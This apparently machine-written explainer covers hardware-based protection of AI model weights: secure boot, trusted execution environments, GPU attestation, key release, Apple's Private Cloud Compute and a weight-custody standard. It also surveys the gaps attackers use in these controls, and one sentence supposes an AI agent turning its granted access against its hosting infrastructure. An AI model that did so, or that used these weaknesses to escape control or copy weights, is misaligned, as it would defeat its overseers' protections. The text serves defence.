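# Hardware-linked software controls and the defence of AI systems against tampering

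## What are hardware-linked software controls, and what tampering are they meant to stop?

A hardware-linked software control is a rule in software that takes effect only when a device proves that it is a particular device or one of an approved kind. The rule may govern whether a program starts, an encrypted file opens, or a chip accepts a job, or what a machine reports about its work. AI developers want such controls mainly for trained models, which are expensive to make and easy to run elsewhere once copied. Some policy researchers also want them for AI chips, to enforce export rules or check how a data centre uses its hardware.

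An everyday example is the iPhone, which runs only approved apps. When the phone switches on, its processor runs code that the factory wrote into the chip's read-only memory and that nobody can change afterwards. That code checks that the next program came from Apple, and that program then checks the operating system. If a check fails, the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*. The operating system applies the same test to apps. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* requires all executable code to carry a signature made with a certificate that Apple issued, and outside the European Union Apple also requires every app to come from its App Store. These controls keep out malicious software, but they also constrain the phone's owner. Owners cannot install a customised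 operating system to get around Apple's restrictions, according to notes from MIT PDOS, an operating-systems research group. AI developers often face the same situation as Apple, because they may need to guard against whoever has the machine.

The literature discusses hardware-linked software controls under other names. *Confidential computing* protects data and models while a processor is working on them. *Hardware locking* changes a model so that it works properly only on chosen hardware. *Hardware-enabled mechanisms*, a term used by policy researchers, are secure components in AI chips or related hardware that help enforce rules or verify compliance. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counts the iPhone's restrictions among these mechanisms. It also cites as precedents the remote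 checks Google runs on the chips in its data centres and the security chips many video games use to catch cheats.

### The basic terms

An AI system's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are usually the part most worth stealing. Whoever has them can copy, run and alter the model. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda based on interviews and a workshop with security and AI experts, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief gets the trained model without that expense or the research behind it. Many of a model's safeguards are also in the weights, and a thief can remove them by training the model further on relatively few examples.

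Protecting weights starts with ordinary cryptography. An encryption key is a secret number used to scramble and unscramble data. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. Engineers call a hash of software, settings or weights a measurement when they record it to detect changes. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner signs with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public key, which cannot be used to sign. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person, company or device. The iPhone's read-only start-up code contains Apple's public key, so it can check Apple's signatures without containing the private key needed to make them.

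The root of trust is the part of a chip where the chain of checks begins, and every later check depends on it. On the iPhone it is the read-only start-up code, which needs no secret to check Apple's signatures. A chip that has to prove its identity or sign evidence about itself also needs its own secret key, which it typically receives at manufacture. Nothing checks the root itself. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend keeping it as small as possible and warn that code that can't be changed can't be patched either.

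A machine can start up from the root in two ways. Secure boot, which the iPhone uses, verifies each program before running it and refuses unapproved software. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains that measured boot instead records the next program's hash in a trusted place and runs the program without verifying it. A machine with altered software can therefore start normally, and the alteration is discovered only if somebody reads the record. The trusted place is often a trusted platform module (TPM), a small security component that also generates its own keys and keeps the private halves inside. The hardware can sign a statement of the measurements, called an attestation, which a remote party can check.

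A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor that the hardware isolates and encrypts, so that even the machine's operator should not be able to read or change what runs there. AMD and Intel sell processors that can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and Nvidia's H100 and later AI chips have a matching mode. Most confidential computing relies on TEEs. They are not by design secure against a physical attacker, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) states, and researchers with access to running machines broke current designs in 2024 and 2025. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a page in a security guide, repeats one vendor's incorrect statement that such enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

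A physically unclonable function (PUF) is another way to give a chip an identity. It is a circuit that responds to a given input differently on each chip because of random manufacturing differences, and the response is hard to copy. The chip can derive a key from this response whenever it needs one, instead of storing it.

### Why a check in software alone fails

Suppose a company ships a model with a program that reads the machine's serial number and stops if the number is not on a list. Anyone who controls the machine can overwrite the instruction that stops the program and run the rest, or leave the program alone and feed it a serial number that is on the list. If the weights are stored on the disk in usable form, the attacker can also bypass the program and load the weights into a different one.

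Moving the check into deeper software adds less protection than it might seem to. Bartock and colleagues observe that an attacker who can exploit a machine's firmware, the low-level software that drives its components, can most likely get around any security control that is also in the firmware. Their example is LoJax, malware discovered in 2018 that hid in the firmware, survived reinstallation of the operating system and went undetected by standard virus scans.

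Nor is it enough to add a security chip that answers yes or no, since an attacker can delete the question. The chip has to hold something without which the work cannot go ahead. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes a design of this kind. Each device has a random secret fused into its processor at manufacture. Since 2015's A9 chip the security subsystem, the Secure Enclave, has generated that secret internally, so that neither Apple nor its suppliers ever see it. Software can ask for data to go through encryption or decryption with keys derived from the secret, but it cannot extract those keys. On newer phones some keys depend on the Secure Enclave's own operating system too. In outline,

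K = f(U, H(S))

where U is the device's secret, S is that operating system, H is a hash and f is a function that mixes the two into a key K. If somebody alters S, the hash changes, the chip produces a different key, and the old data stay unreadable. If somebody moves the storage to another phone, U is different and the result is the same. There is no "if" to delete. It also matters where the hash comes from. Start-up code or a separate monitor in the hardware supplies it, so a doctored operating system cannot simply hand in the hash of the approved one.

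An attacker could still extract U from the chip, which takes a physical attack or a flaw in the hardware. They could also find a bug in the approved software, which has the right hash and therefore the right key. The easiest method may be to wait until the machine has decrypted the data for use and copy them from memory. A model on an ordinary server is exposed to this kind of copying because the processor needs the weights in readable form to compute with them. TEEs are meant to prevent it.

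### Unlock, bind, refuse, testify

Hardware-linked controls do four different jobs, and products often combine them.

To *unlock* something is to keep it encrypted until a device passes a check, then supply the key. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a commercial system for running confidential workloads on rented computers, in which a key service releases the decryption key for a model's weights only after attestation succeeds. Engineers call this key release. A phone's passcode works on a related principle. The phone combines the passcode with the chip's secret, so a thief has to make guesses on that phone. After a set number of failures, ten on an iPhone, the hardware erases the protected data.

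To *bind* data or a model is to make it usable only on one device or group of devices, without an outside party having to approve each use. The phone's storage is bound. For AI, *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licensing weights to a single device so that the buyer cannot transfer them. The paper describes this as new, to its authors' knowledge, and contrasts it with the usual use of TEEs in machine learning, protecting a model's owner from the company that rents out the computer.

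Some controls block a program or job from running. Secure boot is the usual example. CNAS describes a more ambitious control for AI chips, called offline licensing. The chip uses up a licence as it performs operations, then slows down or turns off until it gets a new one.

To *testify* is to produce signed evidence of what a machine is or what it ran. Google's data-centre checks do this, and CNAS suggests that chips could also report how much computation a training run used without exposing the developer's code or data. Evidence stops tampering only if somebody acts on it. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, says that attestations have no effect on security if the party that checks them merely logs them where nobody looks. In C8s the two jobs run in sequence, and whether the key service releases a key depends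 on the evidence.

None of the four is inherently good or bad for the user, since much depends on who holds the keys. CNAS compares the Secure Enclave with the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device that was supposed to increase security but had a built-in back door for government officials.

### What counts as tampering, and who might do it

Tampering is unauthorised change to a model, its software, its hardware or the evidence about them. An employee who quietly retrains the company's model to drop a safeguard has tampered with it, and so has one who edits the log that would have shown the retraining. Copying the weights onto a private drive is theft, and running an intact model without permission is neither theft nor tampering. A control that works against one of these acts may do nothing about the others. Encryption can keep a model secret without letting outsiders tell which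 model is running, and a published hash lets everybody detect a change but does not keep the model secret. However, a thief can go on to modify the stolen copy on a machine where no control applies.

How well a control works depends on what the attacker can access. A remote intruder starts with whatever the compromised account or program can access, which may be little. But an intruder who gains full control of an ordinary server can read its memory, including any model weights. Encrypting the disk and network traffic does not prevent this.

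Insiders already have valid credentials and know where things are. Gekker and colleagues judge that one compromised employee could steal years of research in minutes. They cite a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, and North Korean operatives who used stolen identities to get technology jobs in the United States. The hardware can help a good deal against insiders, because it can withhold the key from people as well as from unapproved programs. But it cannot stop an insider whose job is to approve the software, because a malicious version with a valid approval passes every check.

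The operator of the machine, typically a cloud company, controls the software that divides a physical computer among its customers. Through that software, an administrator can ordinarily inspect a customer's memory, substitute programs and take snapshots of a running system. C8s treats all of that software as hostile, along with the administrators and the storage, and relies on the processor to keep them out. Asad and colleagues acknowledge the awkward assumption that the cloud company, which usually owns the building too, will not probe the hardware, even though the design distrusts everything the company does through software. No TEE prevents the operator from switching the machine off at any time.

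A customer who owns the hardware and keeps it on site can open the case and take as long as an attack requires. This kind of attacker matters more as developers put closed models on customers' own servers, a use that Gekker and colleagues expect confidential computing to make possible. Smugglers can also get this kind of access to chips. CNAS recounts a reported case in which a smuggler ordered 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Makers of commercial hardware-enabled mechanisms do not usually design them to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

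A state can combine all these positions. It can recruit insiders, buy the same hardware to practise on, and pay for laboratories that read secrets from a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. Security researchers grade attackers by operational capacity, and the top grade, OC5, covers the most highly resourced states. Gekker and colleagues say that no commercial testing service can fully simulate an OC5 attacker. A state may not need to break any protections if it can compel a cloud provider to install a compromised build, a case the Trusted Computing Group considers. Customers who cannot inspect the program then get no real assurance from its hash.

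Every control described so far depends on the chip supplier. C8s, like other systems of its kind, lists AMD and Intel among the parties that must be trusted, because their keys are used to verify everything else. *HAMLOCK* (2025), a study of hardware attacks on AI models, assumes an attacker inside a chip foundry or design house who can change the circuit's design files. This attacker may also have the model's weights, since a hardware vendor can need the model and a few sample inputs to verify performance. The attacker could then alter both the model and the chip it runs on.

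An AI agent could also act against the infrastructure that hosts it, starting from whatever access its operators gave it for its work.

### An early proposal

The idea of applying secure hardware to AI models is older than the products now on sale. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that followed a 2017 workshop at Oxford, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether chip designers could build in features to prevent copying, restrict access and make audits easier. These features correspond to binding, refusing and testifying. They imagined a chip from which nobody could copy a trained model without first deleting the original. A model could then move between machines without increasing the number of copies, which would make it possible to strictly limit how many copies of a dangerous system exist.

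Brundage and colleagues also borrowed ideas from the hardware that protects cryptographic keys. Some of it is tamper-evident, meaning it shows afterwards that somebody opened it. Tamper-responsive hardware reacts at once, for example by erasing its keys. They suggested that an organisation could make a believable promise about how it would run a system by fixing certain software properties in a chip that would break down if anybody tampered with it. But they put most of this as questions, including how applicable existing secure processor designs were to protecting AI systems from tampering. Secure processors cost significantly more than ordinary ones, nobody to their knowledge had developed one specifically for AI, and a manufacturer could undermine the security of its own product.

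Eight years later, TEEs on AI chips are commercial products. Gekker and colleagues still regard them as too weak to withstand a sustained attack by a leading state, because even the best deployments depend on dozens of components and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. They propose a "secure weight module", similar to the 2018 chip, that would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure, with no operating system and only a narrow interface for questions and answers. They think it is probably several years from production. It would not stop a customer with ordinary access from copying the model by training a second one on its answers.

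## How does a machine prove which software and model it is running?

Remote attestation lets a machine prove to someone elsewhere what hardware it has and what software it started with. A hospital might require it before sending patient records to a rented server, and an AI developer before sending a model. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from an internet standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), divides the work among three roles. The attester, the machine being checked, produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks that evidence. The relying party uses the verifier's result to decide whether to send data, release a key or grant access. One organisation can fill two of these roles, as when a bank is the relying party and also runs its own verifier.

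The machine's operator may be hostile, and all messages pass through their software and network. The procedure therefore has to give the right answer even if the operator records or alters the messages.

### From the fused key to the verdict

Nvidia's H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most AI computation. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) traced how the H100 attests to its own state. They relied mostly on logs of what passed between the chip and the open parts of Nvidia's driver.

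At the factory, Nvidia burns a unique private key into fuses in each GPU's silicon, where only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. Nvidia also signs a certificate for the matching public key. A counterfeit chip, or a program imitating a chip, can copy the certificate but cannot sign anything with the private key.

When the GPU switches on, secure boot accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The chip also mixes its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key pair, the attestation key, which it uses to sign reports. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, on the same principle as the iPhone's storage keys. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which links the two keys.

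The main processor builds up its evidence as a chain. In the example that Birkholz and colleagues give, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. Each layer measures the next one before starting it, so no program has to report its own hash. The hardware typically keeps the results in registers that software can add to but not overwrite. To add a measurement m to a register R, it computes

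R_new = H(R_old ∥ m)

where H is a hash function and ∥ means joining two pieces of data end to end. Every later value depends on all the earlier ones, so malicious software that starts late cannot erase the record of how it got in.

The verifier now sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The GPU puts the nonce in its report and signs the whole:

s = Sign(a, n ∥ m₁ ∥ … ∥ m₆₄)

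Here *a* is the private attestation key, *n* is the nonce, and the *m*'s are the report's 64 measurement records, which contain hashes of components such as firmware and configuration. Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report, install different software and keep sending the old report. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same exchange for Nvidia's GPUs.

The verifier next checks the H100's chain of five certificates, which runs from the attestation key through the individual chip, Nvidia's provisioning authority and the chip model to Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. Three of the five come from the driver, which an attacker may have compromised. The verifier therefore discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy. Otherwise, an attacker could create a fake root and sign an entire false chain under it. The verifier also checks with an Nvidia service whether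 any certificate has been revoked, for instance because a key leaked.

At this point the verifier has confirmed that the report is genuine and recent. To check that the software is the right software, it needs reference values, which are the measurements that approved software should produce. Nvidia generates them whenever it builds a driver or a new version of the GPU's firmware, and hosts them in signed files called reference integrity manifests. The verifier reads the version numbers in the report, downloads the matching manifests and checks their signatures. It then compares the report's measurements with the reference values one by one, and the GPU fails the check if any of them don't match.

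Outdated firmware with a known flaw can still match its manifest, because the verifier fetches the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports. An example listing in the IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* includes driver version 535.104.05, while a sample result from Intel (2026), in the documentation for its verification service Trust Authority, shows version 590.48.01. To keep old versions out, Nvidia must withdraw the manifest's certificate or the verifier must require a minimum version. Flawed firmware might also report a false version. The derived attestation key helps with this because its certificate is tied to particular firmware. Intel's sample includes a check that the firmware identity in the certificates matches the one in the report.

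The verdict is a signed list of results. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* defines entries for whether the nonce matches and whether the measurements agree with the manifests. Intel's sample also shows that secure boot is on and debugging is off, and gives an overall result of true or false. The relying party then applies its own policy and may still reject a GPU that passed. Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to deliver the verdict. The machine can obtain it once and show it to several parties, like a passport, or each party can send the machine's evidence to a verifier, as an employer does with a background check. The first method saves work, but the relying party has to decide how old a verdict it will accept.

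### Why an AI server needs evidence from both processor and GPU

A GPU depends on an ordinary processor to run its driver, load the weights and send it work. That processor has to protect the software that does this, usually by running it in a confidential virtual machine (a virtual machine inside a TEE). Intel's documentation therefore describes a GPU on its own as an incomplete TEE, and Asad and colleagues treat the processor as the anchor for the whole server's attestation.

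A verifier needs to check both the GPU and the processor. If it checked only the GPU, a genuine H100 with the right firmware could pass even though the server's operator was copying the weights from ordinary memory before they reached it. If it checked only the processor, the operator could attach a GPU with its protections turned off, and a sound virtual machine would send it the weights. *PAL*M* (2026), a research system for attesting to properties of large generative models, therefore requires the virtual machine to obtain and check a token from the GPU first.

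A valid processor report and a valid GPU report could still come from two different servers, so something has to bind them together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Manifold Labs does this in a network where anonymous owners rent out AI servers. The servers use Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which isolate and encrypt a virtual machine. The virtual machine first gets Nvidia's signed report on its GPUs, then embeds that report, with details of the server, in a field left free for such data in the processor's own attestation. The processor's signature therefore covers the GPU's evidence too, and nobody can swap in a report from another machine afterwards. The processor's measurements also show that the program collecting the evidence is the expected one, since a different program could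 collect a GPU report from somewhere else.

Intel's service checks the processor's evidence itself, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia, and includes Nvidia's signed result in its own. The customer gets two independent verifiers but depends on both. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's service issues no result. Customers can run a local GPU verifier instead, although it still gets its reference values from Nvidia.

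After start-up, the driver and GPU need a private channel because the operator can tap the hardware that connects them. They agree on a shared secret and derive separate keys from it for different tasks and directions, 44 in all on the H100 that Gu and colleagues studied. The sender encrypts data and puts it in shared memory, and the receiver decrypts it inside its own protected memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain validates, so a failed check also prevents the data transfer.

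Large models need several GPUs, and an attacker could also eavesdrop on the links between them. According to Gu and colleagues, the H100's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but, for speed, not between the GPUs themselves. The later Blackwell chips encrypt those links as well. Manifold's servers use Protected PCIe, some of them with H100s, so an owner who could tap the links between those GPUs might read the data even though the server passes every attestation check.

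The relying party must also confirm that the machine it checked is the one receiving its data. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) treats this as a separate requirement, because an operator could otherwise present evidence from a sound machine and route the connection to another. A common solution is to include the connection's public key in the signed evidence, so that only the attested machine can decrypt the data sent to it.

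An ordinary attestation also doesn't show where the machine is, which matters because someone with physical access can attack a TEE and may then be able to forge its reports. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose linking the virtual machine's attestation to evidence from a TPM that the cloud company vouches for. An attacker with a compromised processor at home would still lack the TPM evidence. Manifold uses a cruder control that records the network address from which a virtual machine first attests and refuses requests from any other, so an owner whose address changes has to request a new virtual machine. However, a network address gives little information about who has physical access to the machine.

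### What outsiders could not inspect

Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of Nvidia's design. The company has published the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools, but the GPU's firmware is closed, as is most of CUDA, the software through which programs use the chip. They substituted their own versions of libraries that the closed software calls, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. They could not settle some questions, such as which of the GPU's internal processors handles attestation, which is one processor according to an Nvidia talk and another according to the patents. The researchers think this makes no difference to security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip.

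They also simulated an attacker on the host computer who reads through the GPU's control registers. With the protections off, 7.94 per cent of roughly 4.2 million reads returned a value other than zero or an error. With them on, the share fell to 0.02 per cent, but 1,042 locations still returned such a value, and no public documentation explains what all of them do.

Commands between the driver and the GPU were encrypted, but some of the data used to manage them was not. An attacker on the host could see and change the pointers that mark which command comes next, and so might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The signals confirming that the GPU had erased memory were also unprotected. The most important path for a model's owner is the one CUDA uses to move the weights. The researchers could not see inside the software, so they could only reason about what should happen on that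 path. They tested a single GPU with drivers that Nvidia has since replaced, and reported their findings to the company.

None of these weaknesses would cause an attestation to fail. The researchers' GPU had the firmware Nvidia shipped, so the measurements would match the manifest whether the design was good or bad.

### How the weights enter the measurement

The GPU's report identifies its firmware, driver and configuration. Nvidia creates the reference values when it builds that software, before it can know which model a customer will load. Evidence of which weights are loaded therefore has to come from the CPU side.

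The natural method is to add a layer to the chain. The firmware measures the kernel, the kernel measures the program that loads the model, and that program hashes the weight file and adds the result to a register or to the free field in the attestation. The loading program must be measured because otherwise it could load one file and report the hash of another. It should also copy the file into protected memory and hash that copy. If it hashed the file on disk and then read it again, an operator who controls the disk could switch files in between.

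As a toy example, suppose a model has two weights, 1 and 2, stored as a text file containing only the characters 12. SHA-256, a standard hash function, turns this file into a string of 64 hexadecimal digits that begins 6b51d431. If the second weight changes to 3, the file reads 13 and its hash begins 3fdba35f. A verifier that uses the first hash as its reference value rejects the second model.

Changing even one weight in a file of several hundred billion changes the file's hash, but the hash doesn't indicate how much the change matters. Harmless rounding and a planted backdoor both cause a mismatch. Compressing a model to run faster also changes the hash, so every approved version needs its own reference value.

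Some attestations do not cover the model. Manifold's start-up measurement covers the firmware, the kernel and the small set of files used early in start-up. A customer who wants proof of which model ran on a rented server would have to add a measurement of the weights.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), the relying party is the user's own phone or computer. When an Apple device's built-in models can't handle a request, such as summarising an email, the device sends it to PCC. Originally, all the PCC servers used Apple's own chips, with the same Secure Enclave and secure boot as an iPhone.

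Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a public log of the measurements of all the code running on the servers. Entries can be added, but removing one would be detected. Before sending a request, the user's device checks the servers' certificates and compares their attested measurements with the log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers whose measurements match can decrypt it. The equipment that routes requests around the data centre never has the keys. If the device finds an inconsistency in the log, it does not send the request and alerts the user, according to Apple's support pages. Apple applies the same integrity protection to the model files as to the code.

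Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software updates come out. A bad build could therefore run for a while before outsiders can examine it, but Apple could not later hide the build's approval. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* also provides source code for the programs that create and check the attestations, along with tools for running the server software on a Mac.

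In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, outside researchers Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple devices and found that it uses the published protocol. They couldn't confirm that the published source code produces the programs Apple ships, because Apple does not offer reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the source and get an identical file. They also found faults in how the service handles the anonymous tokens that authorise requests. Some tokens meant for single use worked between two and five times. The servers also accepted one kind of token with its signature blanked out, although Apple's published source contains a check for that signature, which shows that reading the source isn't enough to know what a server does. An attacker would still have needed a second, valid token to get in this way.

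EY's audit of the hardware side, the *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), concluded that Apple's controls over preparing and certifying the servers were effective from May 2025 to April 2026. EY wrote the report for Apple and specified customers and does not allow others to rely on it. The report gives no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services.

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a second append-only record, which lists every piece of Google hardware in the system. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from different vendors, so a stolen key from one of them should not be enough to forge it. Apple also considers it necessary to measure and publish the host's software, because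 the host might be able to spy on a confidential virtual machine through side channels such as timing. In Google's announcement, *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say that the two companies built an open-source version of that host software for outsiders to inspect. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview.

Google's counterpart, Private AI Compute, initially gave outsiders less to check. Google had an external auditor review the design for the first release and left further attestation and transparency for later.

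### What a valid attestation leaves open

A correct attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If a developer approves a model with a hidden backdoor, attestation will still confirm that every server is running that model, because its hash matches the approved one. RAND's security guide uses the word more loosely, to mean technical assurance about properties such as a model's performance, fairness and robustness. A hardware report covers such properties only if measured software has tested them and added the results.

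The Trusted Computing Group argues that a software hash is meaningful only when it is tied to something like an audit. Since nobody can audit every program for every customer, it suggests that vendors pay for one review that all their customers can use, or publish their software for anyone to examine. Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. But if a customer's device refuses software that isn't listed in a public log, as Apple's devices do, an operator can't give that customer a malicious version without listing it in the log.

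Another limit is that the usual measurement covers only the software at launch. Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, which is why it adds no delay to individual requests. An attacker who later exploits a bug in the approved program can take control of it without changing the launch measurement. The launch measurement also stays the same if the program loads different weights after the check without measuring them.

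Repeating the attestation helps only in part. Manifold's machines repeat it about every 72 minutes, with a new nonce each time. This can catch a GPU that has left its protected mode or a virtual machine that has restarted with different software. It would probably miss an intruder who changes a running program in memory, because the start-up measurements stay the same. Apple tries to keep its start-up measurements informative by preventing its servers from loading new code while they run, and it leaves out the remote access tools that administrators normally use. A bug in the approved code could still defeat these protections.

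Someone also has to decide which reference values are good. Nvidia decides for its GPUs, Manifold computes the expected measurements for its virtual machines, and Apple approves the software for PCC. A relying party can set a stricter policy, but it can rarely produce its own values for closed firmware. Birkholz and colleagues leave the definition of a "good" state to whoever writes the policy.

That person may also be under pressure to be lenient. The Trusted Computing Group points out that one false alarm can condemn hardware worth millions, and that the largest AI computers need almost every component working. An operator who has seen many false alarms has a reason to loosen the policy, which also lets more altered machines through.

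## How can a model stay encrypted until an approved machine asks for it?

Companies that want to use a commercial AI model on confidential data have usually had two choices. They can send the data to the developer's servers, which keeps the model's weights safe but moves the data off the company's premises. Or they can download a model with open weights and keep the data in-house, where anyone with access can copy the model. Key release lets them run a closed model on their own machines. The developer ships the weights encrypted, and a key server gives the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation meets the developer's conditions. Nvidia's *Introduction* to its reference design for such deployments adds that customers with heavy use want to depend less on metered fees.

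Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes distrust among three parties. The model's owner worries that the server operator will copy the weights. The operator worries that the software it has agreed to run is malicious, and the data's owner worries about both the model's owner and the operator.

### From the laboratory to the customer's data centre

Suppose a laboratory licenses a model to a bank, which will run it in its own data centre. The laboratory picks a random key k and encrypts the weights W with it:

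C = Enc(k, W)

The bank can store and copy the encrypted file C freely, because C is useless without k, which only the laboratory has at this point.

The laboratory also builds and signs the disk image for a confidential virtual machine, which contains the operating system, the program that will serve the model and the client that collects attestation evidence. It writes a key-release policy that sets out the software, hardware and settings it will accept. In Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the laboratory then loads the key and the policy into a key-management system on the customer's premises.

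That is a surprising place for the key, since the customer is best placed to copy the model. According to the *Conclusion* of Nvidia's design, the model's provider still controls the keys. That can only be true if the key server is protected from the people who run the building. The server could keep its keys in a hardware security module, which is a tamper-resistant device, or run in a TEE of its own. Confidential AI, which develops C8s, the system for confidential workloads on rented computers, describes the second arrangement in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*.

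The bank's staff now configure the firmware, switch the GPU into its protected mode and start the laboratory's image. None of them has k. If the launch settings leave out the TEE or the approved image, the launch software should refuse to start the machine. With a subtler change, the machine may still start, but it gets no key. Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* requires attestation to fail if even the number or type of virtual processors differs from the approved build.

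The running virtual machine requests the key, receives a nonce, and sends back signed evidence about the processor, the GPU and its own software. The verifier rejects the evidence if it is old, if any measurement is unexpected, or if a security feature is turned off. It also fails closed, meaning that it rejects even a sound machine if the certificates or revocation lists it needs are missing or out of date. This protects the laboratory, but an expired certificate or a broken key server can stop the bank from restarting a model it has paid for.

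If the evidence passes, a key broker confirms who is asking and what the verifier decided. It then sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can open. One way to do this is for the virtual machine to generate a fresh key pair and tie the public half, p, to its attestation. The broker sends

S = Enc(p, k)

and the bank's network can carry S without exposing k. If either check fails, k stays with the broker, and the bank's staff get an error that identifies the key, the policy version and the request.

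The virtual machine now has k too. It decrypts C inside its protected memory, loads the weights into the GPU over an encrypted channel, and starts accepting requests. From then on, the weights stay secret only if the TEE works as intended and the approved program has no bug that lets a user read its memory.

The last step is to keep a log. Nvidia's *Required Capabilities* calls for it to record every attestation and key release, but no prompts, answers, weights, keys or customer data. The laboratory can therefore learn that a machine received the key under a given policy without learning what the bank asked the model.

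The bank gives up some control in return. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* specifies an image with remote login disabled and no administrator's command line, so the bank's administrators cannot log in to a machine on their own premises. The bank can still decide which inputs the machine receives, where its outputs go and what it may log.

### One server, many programs

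The bank's server may run software besides the model. Data centres often use Kubernetes, a system that starts and moves programs across many machines, which makes it harder to decide what should get the key.

Confidential AI ran into the problem with C8s, whose attestations cover a whole server as it was at launch, before anyone knows which programs Kubernetes will start there. Two programs on the same server therefore have the same attestation. If the broker checked only the attestation, a rogue developer at the bank could start a program on the model's server and use it to get the model's key. The broker also can't rely on Kubernetes to identify the programs, because the operator controls Kubernetes and could falsify its answers.

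C8s therefore gives each program its own identity and makes the key depend on it. A program from a different image receives the encrypted volume but not the key. The same happens if someone starts the approved program with different arguments, which matters because a harmless program may have an option that writes its data to disk.

Nvidia's container design avoids the shared attestation by running each group of containers in its own small virtual machine, so there are more virtual machines to start and attest.

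### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each of these systems has its own policy format and broker. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard called the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), which lets a model's maker state when and where machines may decrypt its weights. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes the release as a developer preview with a specification, a Python software kit and a public test suite. The standard is meant for laboratories whose customers insist on running models on infrastructure they control, and for companies that have fine-tuned open models on their own data.

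The exchange is much like the bank's. The workload requests a single-use challenge. The processor's attestation, and the GPU's if the policy requires one, ties together the challenge, a measurement of the workload and a public key for that launch. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then uses the public key to encrypt the weights' decryption key for that workload.

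According to Help Net Security, OPAQUE reports successful runs of this exchange with an Nvidia H100 and, separately, with AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of the software kit gave the same output for all 5,948 files compared. The hardware runs are evidence that the protocol works with real attestations from three chip makers. But public cloud customers can't open the servers, so the runs don't cover the harder case the standard is meant for, where the customer owns the building.

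Outsiders can check less. The public suite has 91 tests in four levels, and all of them pass. They use synthetic certificates instead of a chip maker's, and they skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. The public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. The passing tests show that the reference code follows its own rules, for example by withholding the key when something doesn't match, but they don't establish whether a given server's hardware is sound.

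Nvidia's requirements for proprietary models on customers' machines overlap heavily with WCM. Both require a fresh challenge and withhold the key if anything doesn't match. Nvidia always requires evidence from both the processor and the GPU, while in WCM the policy determines whether GPU evidence is needed. Nvidia doesn't prescribe a format and accepts any system that produces equivalent evidence and enforces equivalent rules, so a laboratory could in principle use WCM to meet Nvidia's requirements.

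Nvidia's and WCM's tests differ more than their rules. Nvidia's acceptance tests check the actual installation. Staff first request a harmless sample key from an approved machine, then repeat the request with an altered image, with the GPU out of its protected mode and with expired certificates. These tests would find a badly configured server, which WCM's public suite cannot. A laboratory would want to run the public suite too, because it is better suited to finding a mistake in a broker's code before anyone installs it.

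Neither kind of test detects evidence forged with a signing key that an attacker has extracted from a chip. OPAQUE acknowledges this and refers to the published attacks.

### Taking the key back

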